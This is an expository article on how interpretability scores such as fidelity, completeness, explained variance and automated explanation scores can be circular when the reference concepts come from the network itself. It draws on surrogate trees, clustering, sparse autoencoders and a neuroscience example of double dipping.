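# Validating interpretability metrics when the reference concepts come from the model itself

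## What interpretability scores measure and where their reference concepts come from

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Much of this work studies concepts, which are properties of an input such as "striped" or "written in French". Researchers look for concepts inside a network and score what they find, for instance by the share of the network's parts that match some concept. Each score requires a set of concepts to compare against, called the reference concepts. Researchers can choose these without looking inside the network, using human labels, the rules of a game, or a rule they planted in the data, which gives an external reference. If they instead extract the concepts from the same network they are scoring, the reference is self-derived.

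Suppose an analyst is studying an image classifier that labels animals in photos, including zebras. The analyst cuts the zebra photos into patches, runs them through the network, and finds a group that produces similar internal states. Most of these patches show black and white bands, so the analyst calls the group "striped". The group is a self-derived reference because the network's internal states determined which patches belong to it. If the analyst had instead collected photos of striped shirts and awnings before running the network, that collection would be an external reference. Both references are called "striped", but scores against them may differ because the network's group might exclude awnings and include some tall grass.

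### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. A layer of $m$ neurons therefore represents each input as a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector in this space that represents the activations of the relevant inputs.

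The usual method for finding a concept's vector comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for "striped", one of their examples, they run photos of striped things and a set of random photos through the network, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "striped" direction. Some of their concepts needed only 30 images from a search engine. Although the direction is inside the network, the reference is still external because people chose which photos count as striped.

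The linear representation hypothesis is a stronger form of the idea that concepts correspond to directions. It holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, where the weight measures how strongly the feature is present. "Feature" has no agreed definition, which causes a lot of confusion about interpretability scores. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise, while other authors use it for whatever the network represents, recognisable or not.

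A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than $m$ features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with two features and one dimension. Let $f_1$ be 1 if an image contains stripes and 0 otherwise, let $f_2$ do the same for wheels, and let the layer store the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means stripes and −1 means wheels. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately leaves a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1%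 at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one cause, but polysemanticity can also occur without it. If two features have directions at right angles to each other, and those directions are rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. In both cases, reading concepts from individual neurons is unreliable, and most current methods look for directions instead.

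### Probes

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations encode a property named in advance. The experimenter labels a set of inputs, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. Sparse probing limits the classifier to at most $k$ neurons. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A simple version ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the top $k$, and fits the classifier on those. If the classifier predicts the label well with $k = 1$, a single neuron tracks the property.

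A probe's result depends on its negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for "is a politician". If the negatives are random words, the probe can't distinguish politicians from people in general. If they are other people's names, it can't distinguish politicians from political content. Similarly, a probe for "striped" trained with plain grey patches as negatives may learn a direction for high contrast and do very well on its test set.

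A good probe score also doesn't show whether the network uses the property. Experimenters train the probe separately from the network, so it may have found only a correlation between activation and concept, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. A low score doesn't prove that the property is absent either. In the stripes-and-wheels code, a linear probe never explains more than half the variance, even though both features can be read from the code.

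### Three ways of extracting concepts from a network

Probing starts from a label. Extraction methods start from the network and produce the concepts themselves, and they are where self-derived references come from.

The oldest of the three is the surrogate tree, a decision tree trained to reproduce a network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built theirs with the TREPAN algorithm. TREPAN generates inputs, runs them through the network to get labels, and chooses the test at each branching point (a split) that best separates those labels. Because the network can label as many generated inputs as needed, every split in their experiments was based on at least 1,000 cases, even deep in the tree where real data are scarce. Readers then take the splits as the network's concepts. For the zebra classifier, given a table of measurements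 for each photo, the top split might be whether the photo has more than six parallel dark bands. The measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and network agree, which differs from accuracy, the share on which the tree is right. On records of votes in the US Congress, TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 95.9% of test cases and was correct on 90.8%. The tree has no access to activations, but its splits are self-derived because the network supplied every label.

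Clustering works on the activations directly. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that produces the kind of "striped" group described above. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes the segments, passes them through the network, and groups those whose activations in a chosen layer lie close together. After discarding outliers, it treats each remaining cluster as a concept. Someone has to look at a cluster to name it "stripes", but the name does not make it an external reference, because the clustering had already determined its members.

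But concepts can be extracted automatically without being derived from the model under study. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) group the input variables of a surrogate tree into concepts before training it. For 134 US economic indicators, they tried both the eight categories in the dataset's documentation and an automatic grouping of strongly correlated variables. Both groupings are external because neither depends on the model, although the surrogate tree that then selects among the concepts learns from the model's predictions.

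Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are now the standard tool for language models. An SAE is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a list of coefficients, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$z(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = D\,z(h) + c.$$

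ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ belongs to one latent. Row $i$ of the matrix $U$, together with the bias $b_i$, determines when that latent is active, and column $i$ of $D$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The vector $c$ is a constant offset. There are many more latents than neurons in the layer. Training adjusts $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to make the following quantity small on average:

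$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(h)\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero; a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code. This penalty also makes active coefficients too small and can leave some latents permanently inactive, as Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients.

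Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average. Neither number involves a label, and even the best values of both would not make an SAE informative. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and offer no insight, presumably by giving each activation vector a latent to itself.

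An SAE trained on the zebra classifier might have a latent that is active mainly on striped patches. Like the cluster, this latent comes from the activations, and a person names it afterwards. The researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has, so their number doesn't show how many features the model has. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the same layer of the same model. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues use "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for what the network represents. Researchers would like to find out whether the two coincide.

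### What is being scored

Interpretability scores evaluate different things, and papers do not always make clear which. Some scores evaluate the network itself. Network Dissection, a method that Lee and colleagues review, compares the image regions where a convolutional filter (roughly, a neuron that scans the whole image) is active with regions that people have labelled with a concept. If the overlap is large enough, the filter counts as a detector for that concept. The number of detectors is a score for the whole network, so one could compare two classifiers by how many stripe and wheel detectors they contain.

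Other scores evaluate the extraction tool. SAEBench compares over 200 SAEs while holding the language model fixed, so differences in score should reflect differences between the SAEs. Finer-grained scores evaluate a single explanation, such as "this latent is active on stripes". For the auto-interpretability score, a language model predicts from that sentence alone where the latent is active.

A score for one of these levels can end up being used for another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes automated scoring as a pipeline in which a language model writes explanations, prediction tasks score them, and the scores for individual latents are combined into a global metric. Scores for explanations thus become a score for the SAE, which readers can easily take as a measure of how interpretable the network itself is. But a poor average could come from a weak explanation writer, a badly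 trained SAE, or a network with few tidy concepts, and the average alone isn't enough to determine which.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) evaluates the metrics themselves, which it calls meta-evaluation. It uses neurons with known concepts to find out which metrics are reliable. Earlier work used such neurons mostly to judge explanations or the methods that generate them.

### What a high score may be used to claim

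If the "striped" cluster gets a high score, a researcher might want to conclude that the concept is faithful to the network, that it is meaningful to people, or that it is one of the units the network computes with. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An account of the zebra classifier in terms of stripes is faithful if the "zebra" output depends on stripes in the way the account describes. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, where a surrogate makes the same predictions as the original model, from internal fidelity, where it also reaches them in the same way. If every zebra in the test photos stands in tall grass,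 a decision tree that splits on grass can match the predictions of a network that relies on stripes, so agreement on outputs doesn't establish that the tree is faithful to the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also think complete faithfulness is probably impossible, since any explanation simplifies, and they argue for measuring faithfulness by degree.

Meaningfulness to people is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, or how convincing an interpretation is to humans. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it by asking 30 participants to pick the odd one out of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time when the images came from ACE's clusters, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. These results are good evidence that the clusters make sense to people, but they don't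 show whether the network relies on them. A text generator trained to imitate human explanations could write equally convincing ones with no connection to the network's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human labels to test faithfulness, because labels reflect people's assumptions about what the model ought to do. Using a hand-picked set of striped photos as the reference avoids circularity. But if the classifier recognises zebras by some texture that has no name, a correct extraction of that texture will score badly against the photos.

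The claim about units is the most demanding. The classifier might have no internal quantity for stripes, only separate ones for thin vertical bands, thick diagonal bands and sharp black-to-white edges, which later layers combine. "It says zebra when it detects stripes" would still be a fair summary, clear to a reader and faithful at a coarse level, even though "striped" would not be a unit of the computation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. Higher levels require that a method has recovered the feature's actual direction, or that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The highest requires that the account predicts the effects of changes it was never fitted to. The levels are not strictly ordered, since a feature's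 values can be readable while its direction remains undetermined. A claim about units needs evidence from the upper levels, and a probe supplies evidence only for the lower ones.

Nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's true features to check against, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives this as the reason the field depends on proxy metrics. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), tests of faithfulness also rely on proxies, which make different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

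## How scores are built from a network's own trees, clusters and dictionaries

### Surrogate trees and fidelity

TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, uses the network both to choose splits and to label the training examples, replacing their true labels. At each node, the network also labels additional generated inputs to test whether nearly all inputs that reach the node belong to one class. If they do, the node becomes a leaf.

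Each generated input must satisfy the splits above its node. If the zebra tree has already split on whether a photo has more than six dark bands, every input generated for the "yes" branch has more than six. TREPAN draws the remaining values independently from each variable's distribution in the training data. This ignores correlations, so the network also labels combinations of values that no real photo would have, and those labels influence the splits.

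TREPAN grows the tree at the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A node that receives 10% of inputs with 50% agreement (0.05) comes before one that receives 40% with 90% agreement (0.04).

A split can combine several conditions in an "m-of-n" rule, which holds when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions do. For example, a 2-of-3 rule might require at least two of hooves, an upright mane and more than six dark bands. TREPAN finds these rules by a greedy search that starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, so a rule that someone reads as one of the network's concepts also reflects how the search was done.

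As a formula, for a network $f$, a tree $T$ and $N$ test inputs, fidelity is

$$\text{fidelity}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,T(x_i) = f(x_i)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The test inputs are real examples that TREPAN did not train on, but the network supplies the answers, as it did during training. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 internal nodes per tree. The 95.9% on the congressional votes was their highest fidelity, and the lowest was 85.7%, on a task about DNA promoters.

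These figures look higher than they should, because two accurate classifiers often agree simply because both are right. On the voting data, the network was right in 92.2% of cases and the tree in 90.8%. There are only two parties, so if their mistakes were independent, they would agree in $0.922 \times 0.908 + 0.078 \times 0.092$, or about 84%, of cases. This is a better baseline for the 95.9% agreement than a coin flip. On heart disease, treated as a yes-or-no diagnosis, both were less accurate, and the same calculation gives about 72%. The tree's fidelity there was 94.1%, arguably the stronger result despite being lower.

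### Different trees with the same fidelity

Fidelity compares only outputs, so different trees can have the same fidelity. Suppose a network labels a photo "zebra" exactly when the photo has both stripes and hooves. One tree can split on stripes first and another on hooves first. Both trees have a fidelity of 1 on every possible input, but a reader who takes the top split as the network's main concept will name stripes from the first tree and hooves from the second.

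Correlated variables make this worse. Renard and colleagues note that a surrogate may arbitrarily pick one variable from a group that carries the same information. In their experiment on US economic data, surrogate trees imitated a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that predicted whether unemployment had fallen. When each split could use up to three conditions, fidelity was 76% for the tree restricted to expert-defined groups of variables, 75% for the one restricted to automatically formed groups, and 72% for an unrestricted TREPAN tree. With one condition per split, the order reversed, to 65%, 71% and 74%. The results varied by several points between test folds, and Renard and colleagues drew no final conclusion from the ranking. They judged interpretability separately, by asking what made sense to an economist. Fidelity gives little reason to believe one of these trees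 over another unless experimenters have planted the decision rule themselves.

A reference can depend on the network even when people labelled the concepts. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, used a large collection of images that people had labelled with concepts such as "wheel" and "sky". For each concept with enough examples, they trained a linear probe on the activations of an image classifier and kept it if its accuracy was at least 75%. They then ran a second set of images through the classifier, recorded which probes responded, and trained a decision tree to predict the classifier's output from those responses. With four classes and a maximum depth of five, the tree matched the classifier on about 91% of images. One path predicts "car" when the "wheel" probe responds, and another predicts "person" when the "eyebrow" probe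 responds and the "wheel" probe doesn't.

The names in this tree are external, but a split on "wheel" depends on whether a probe responded to the network's activations, not on whether the image contains a wheel. If most of the labelled wheels were on cars, the probe may have learned to detect cars, and the reader would learn very little from "wheel, therefore car". To check, one could replace the probe responses with human labels for the same images and measure how much the fidelity drops.

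### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

A fidelity score applies only to the set of inputs it was measured on. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens on other inputs. They simplified the attention step of small language models, which compares a "query" vector for the current position with "key" vectors for earlier positions to determine which of those positions the model draws on. One simplification kept only a few dimensions of these vectors. Another replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster, much as older methods did to extract rules from recurrent networks.

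The first task was to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. On nesting patterns from training, a simplified model with four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for harder strings.

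A third simplification, which made the model attend only to its highest-scoring position, had the opposite problem. It was faithful on new patterns, but it did slightly better than the original at depths greater than any in training, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the model.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. Agreement between the simplified and original models was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head that seems to specialise in copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

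They suggest two explanations, and both plausibly apply to surrogate trees. The inputs used to fit the simplification may not include the cases where a feature matters, and more varied inputs would then help. Or the feature may be present but account for so little of the variation that the simplification discards it. TREPAN partly addresses the first problem by generating inputs beyond the training data. But a tree with only 15 internal nodes still has to omit most distinctions, and it will tend to omit those that affect few inputs.

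### Clusters, directions and the completeness score

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate reproduces a network's outputs. The completeness score similarly measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when only the concepts found in its activations are kept. It comes from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019).

Their method cuts the network at one layer. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the activations there and $h$ the rest of the network, so that the full network is $f(x) = h(\Phi(x))$. In an image classifier, such a layer holds a separate activation vector for each of many overlapping patches. One layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, has 49 patches with 512 numbers each. Given $m$ concept vectors, the method proceeds as follows:

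- It takes the inner product of each patch's activation vector with each concept vector, which measures how closely the patch matches the concept.
- It sets values below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest, which gives the concept scores $v_c(x)$, with $m$ numbers per patch.
- A decoder $g$ turns the concept scores back into activations for the layer, and $h$ classifies the result.

The completeness score is then

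$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ means that the best possible decoder is used. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as the decoder. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the classifier is right 82% of the time when it has only the decoded concepts. The score is

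$$\eta = \frac{0.82 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = \frac{0.72}{0.80} = 0.90.$$

The score rates concepts as a set, and leaving one out can make a large difference. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs whether an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no properties are present. Completeness is 1 for all $m$ properties together but 0 for any $m-1$ of them, because the missing property can always flip the answer.

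Completeness is less circular than fidelity in one respect, because the labels $y$ are external. But those labels may be unsuitable for explaining a model. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, point out that if the question is how a person's profession affects a model's loan decision, it doesn't matter whether that person later repaid the loan. They replace $y$ with the model's output, which turns completeness into a form of fidelity.

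They also show what the score then measures in a simple case. For a single yes-or-no concept $c$ and a model $h$ with two outputs, both coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the best accuracy from the concept alone is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \; P(c(x) = \ell).$$

Suppose half of all photos contain tall grass, and the classifier outputs "zebra" for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Both averages have magnitude 0.8, so the accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. As with a surrogate tree that splits on grass, the result is the same if the classifier actually responds to stripes. Feng and colleagues therefore describe completeness as a measure of sufficiency, meaning that the concept is enough to predict the output.

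Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find the concepts. They train the concept vectors and the decoder together to predict the correct labels, with an extra term that rewards vectors for lying close to groups of similar patches and far from one another. Measuring completeness on new images guards against memorisation, but the concepts were still trained to score well. On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two matched mostly negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. When Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of each concept to the reviews, the classifier's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 and 0.364 for the negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the positive ones. This is better evidence than the completeness score that the concepts matter to the classifier, because it comes from changing the input and measuring the effect on the output.

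### What random directions would score

The completeness formula does not require concept vectors to mean anything, so even random vectors can score well. Without the threshold and the rescaling, a patch with activation vector $\phi$ has concept scores $C\phi$, where the rows of the matrix $C$ are $m$ random directions. If $m$ is at least as large as the number of dimensions, these scores almost certainly determine $\phi$ exactly, and the decoder can recover it by solving a set of linear equations. The rest of the network then receives the original activations and performs as well as before, so the completeness is 1. In the VGG-16 layer, 512 random directions would be enough. A threshold of zero would remove the negative scores, but adding the opposite of each direction would recover them.

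Researchers normally use far fewer concepts than this. Yeh and colleagues ended up with 53 for 50 animal classes. But the decoder needs only enough information to tell the classes apart, and it receives $m$ numbers for every patch, so even four directions would provide 196 numbers in the VGG-16 layer. The later layers of a trained classifier have also mostly separated the classes already. A modest number of random directions would probably preserve much of that separation, particularly with only two classes and a flexible decoder.

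Yeh and colleagues leave open the question of how much. They compare their method with ACE, k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions along which the data vary most) and a version of their own method trained without the completeness objective. That last version scored much lower, so not every set of directions gets a high score. But its vectors still had to lie close to groups of similar patches, and they may well retain less information than random ones. Yeh and colleagues also prove that, under very strict assumptions, PCA directions maximise a squared-error version of completeness, even though they regard those directions as hard to interpret. A high completeness score seems to reflect how much information the directions retain, whether or not they correspond to concepts.

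Concepts with high completeness can also be correct. In artificial images with 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels, participants could identify all five from the concepts that Yeh and colleagues extracted, compared with an average of about 3.9 for PCA and 3.0 for ACE. But confirming this required knowing the five shapes. For an ordinary classifier, I would want any completeness score reported alongside the score for an equal number of random directions, using the same decoder.

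### GCExplainer

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapts both ACE and the completeness score to graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule or a discussion thread, and repeatedly update each node's activations using those of its neighbours. GCExplainer takes the activations after the last update and divides the nodes into $k$ groups with k-means, which places each node in the group with the nearest centre. It treats each group as a concept. A decision tree then predicts a node's label from its group alone, and the tree's accuracy is the completeness score.

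Unlike the original definition, this one neither subtracts chance accuracy nor divides by the network's accuracy. It also uses a very simple decoder. A tree given only a node's group can do no better than assign each group its most common label, so the score measures how well the groups separate the labels. One would expect good separation in the last layer of a trained classifier, because training has pushed nodes with different labels apart. In the extreme case, k-means would find one group per class, and the score would be about as high as the network's accuracy even though the "concepts" were just the classes.

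On one artificial dataset, the network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a five-node "house" or as outside any house. It was right 95.6% of the time. The completeness score was 0.810 with five groups, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen. Magister and colleagues recommend using the score to choose the number of groups, $k$, so the same score helps select the reference concepts and later evaluates them. They also treat a low score, such as the 0.713 they obtained on a dataset of molecules, as a sign that $k$ should be larger.

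In four of their seven datasets, the score was higher than the network's accuracy. On Reddit threads, the score was 0.967 and the network's accuracy was 0.899. If both figures cover the same examples, the tree must have been right in some cases where the network was wrong, so it can't have described what the network did in those cases. Using the network's outputs as labels, as Feng and colleagues do, would avoid this.

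Magister and colleagues report a second measure, purity, which counts how many changes it takes to turn the neighbourhood of one node in a group into that of another. A purity of 0 means the neighbourhoods are identical. The groups still come from the network, but purity compares neighbourhoods in the input graph, so it can reveal a group with no common structure. On the house dataset, with ten groups and neighbourhoods extending two steps from each node, the average purity was 3.4.

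### Dictionaries and automatic explanations

The most direct score for a sparse autoencoder is explained variance, which measures how well it reconstructs the network's activations from those same activations. Like completeness, it is higher when more information is retained. If every latent could be active at once, any set of independent directions could reconstruct the activations perfectly as long as there were as many directions as dimensions, so explained variance is informative only alongside L0, the average number of active latents per input. The auto-interpretability score is meant to measure whether anyone can understand the latents.

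Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the language model and record where each latent is active. For each latent, a second language model, the explainer, reads 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writes an explanation. One explanation described words for directional movement or change, such as "return" and "retreat". A scorer, also a language model, then uses the explanation to try to predict the latent's activity in other passages. Writing explanations for a million latents would cost about $200.

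The choice of passages affects the explanation. If the explainer is given only those where the latent is most active, it tends to write a precise explanation that misses weaker activity. If it is given passages from the whole range, the explanation can be too broad to be useful. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no active passages to use for them.

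There are several ways to score the prediction:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and says which ones activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer says whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent is active.

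Detection and fuzzing can disagree in informative ways. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and the explanation is "the word 'bank'". The explanation can do well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but it will do worse on detection if some of the passages use "bank" in the financial sense. If the passages were chosen at random, few would mention banks, and the mistake could easily go unnoticed. The negative examples for a probe present the same problem.

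In each case, the description is scored against the latent's own activity. A high score means that a language model can predict this activity from a short description, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the latent. A latent with a low score can still be important. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words related to reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activated it had no simple description.

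The scores also depend heavily on the procedure. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs for two language models, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

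which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. Rewording an explanation had little effect on simulation scores, with an ICC of 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other. But when they drew a new random set of passages from the same collection, the ICC was approximately zero. A latent's simulation score on one draw was almost useless for predicting its score on the next. None of the metrics did well on this test, and the highest ICC was 0.35, for fuzzing on the smaller model.

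Average scores were much steadier, which can hide the problem. They also matter more for comparing SAEs, but the procedure affected them more than the choice of SAE did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A low ICC could partly mean that the latents hardly differ in how interpretable they are. Ranking them would then make little sense, yet researchers often pick the highest-scoring latents for further study.

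### Scoring latents without explanations

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) leave out the explanation when they score a latent, because a bad explanation can make a good latent look uninterpretable. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five short passages and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent at all. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

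The first version of the study covered 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model. The extended version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), covers 105. People found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the other passages were among those that activated the latent most. Accuracy was above 80% for about a third of latents and below 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, ranked the latents similarly to people, with a correlation of 0.83.

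These results support the idea that many latents have a recognisable pattern, but the test has weaknesses. The human participants were the two authors, who knew what SAE latents tend to look like. The passages also had highlighted tokens, which marked where the latent was active in the four passages that activated it but were chosen at random in the intruder. A participant could sometimes find the intruder because its highlights looked arbitrary, without working out what the other passages had in common. The reference is also still self-derived, even though the judges are external, because the latent determined which four passages belong together. The test can't separate patterns the network learned from regularities in the text, which is why other researchers compute such scores on networks with random weights.

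Paulo and Belrose also used the test to study whether a latent means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages activated the latent, but one did so more strongly or weakly than the others. If latents were simple yes-or-no detectors for one concept, the odd one out should be impossible to find. When four passages had the strongest activity and one had the weakest, a language model found it 51% of the time. In the reverse case it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most latents are therefore not simple detectors, and an explanation based on the strongest examples may not describe the weaker ones.

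Their second method takes less compute. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the score measures whether passages that activate the latent are more similar to one another than to passages that don't. Its correlation with human intruder detection was only 0.48 in the first version, but rose to 0.78 in the extended version, after Paulo and Belrose had trained the embedding model further on passages from about 300 other latents. They chose latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The improved method therefore learned partly from latents that had already done well on the older scores, and its highest correlation, 0.87, is with fuzzing.

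The choice between the older scores, fuzzing and detection, is also complicated because the more stable one appears to agree less with human judgement. Fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder detection, while the detection score had a correlation of only 0.48. But van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable of their metrics and advised against relying on fuzzing alone. The two studies used different SAEs and different sets of latents, so the conflict may be less sharp than it looks.

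## What a score against the network's own concepts can and cannot show

A score against a self-derived reference can be high for three reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned:

- The extraction procedure optimised the reference for the same quantity that the score measures.
- Researchers used the same data to choose the concepts and to test them.
- The same language model, or a similar one, wrote the explanations and graded them.

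All three make a score circular, but they need different remedies. For example, new test data can correct for reused data, but it doesn't help if the procedure optimised the reference for the score.

### Optimising the reference for the score

SAE training minimises the same error used to calculate explained variance, and TREPAN chooses its splits to match the same labels used to measure fidelity. In both cases, a high score mostly shows that the optimisation worked.

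TREPAN's high fidelity on congressional votes is still informative about how that network treats such records, because the optimisation could have failed. Some networks surely behave in ways that no tree with 15 internal nodes can imitate. But the high fidelity is weak evidence that the network uses the tree's splits, because TREPAN would have searched for the best-scoring splits whether or not the network used them.

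Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should state what results they would expect if their hypothesis were false, as well as if it were true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the zebra classifier relies on tall grass. Fidelity could test this on photos of zebras on bare ground, but not on photos where every zebra stands in grass, because there a tree that splits on grass would score well whether or not the classifier relies on it.

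### Double dipping

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes "double dipping" as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result is not independent of the selection. Its main example uses brain scans, which measure activity in many small volumes called voxels. Participants looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The experimenters then used the voxels in one brain region to try to decode which judgement a participant was making.

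They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, and only afterwards divided the scans into a training half and a test half. The decoder was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its accuracy was about the same when they replaced the scans with random numbers. With so many voxels, some will differ between conditions in the same way in both halves by chance, and the selection had favoured those.

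When Kriegeskorte and colleagues made the selection independent of the test data, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the judgement in the real scans. The decoder could still identify the type of object, but its accuracy fell from over 90% to about 75%. Double dipping had therefore produced the apparent decoding of the judgement and inflated the accuracy for object type. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% double dipped in at least one analysis, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think that all of those papers reached wrong conclusions.

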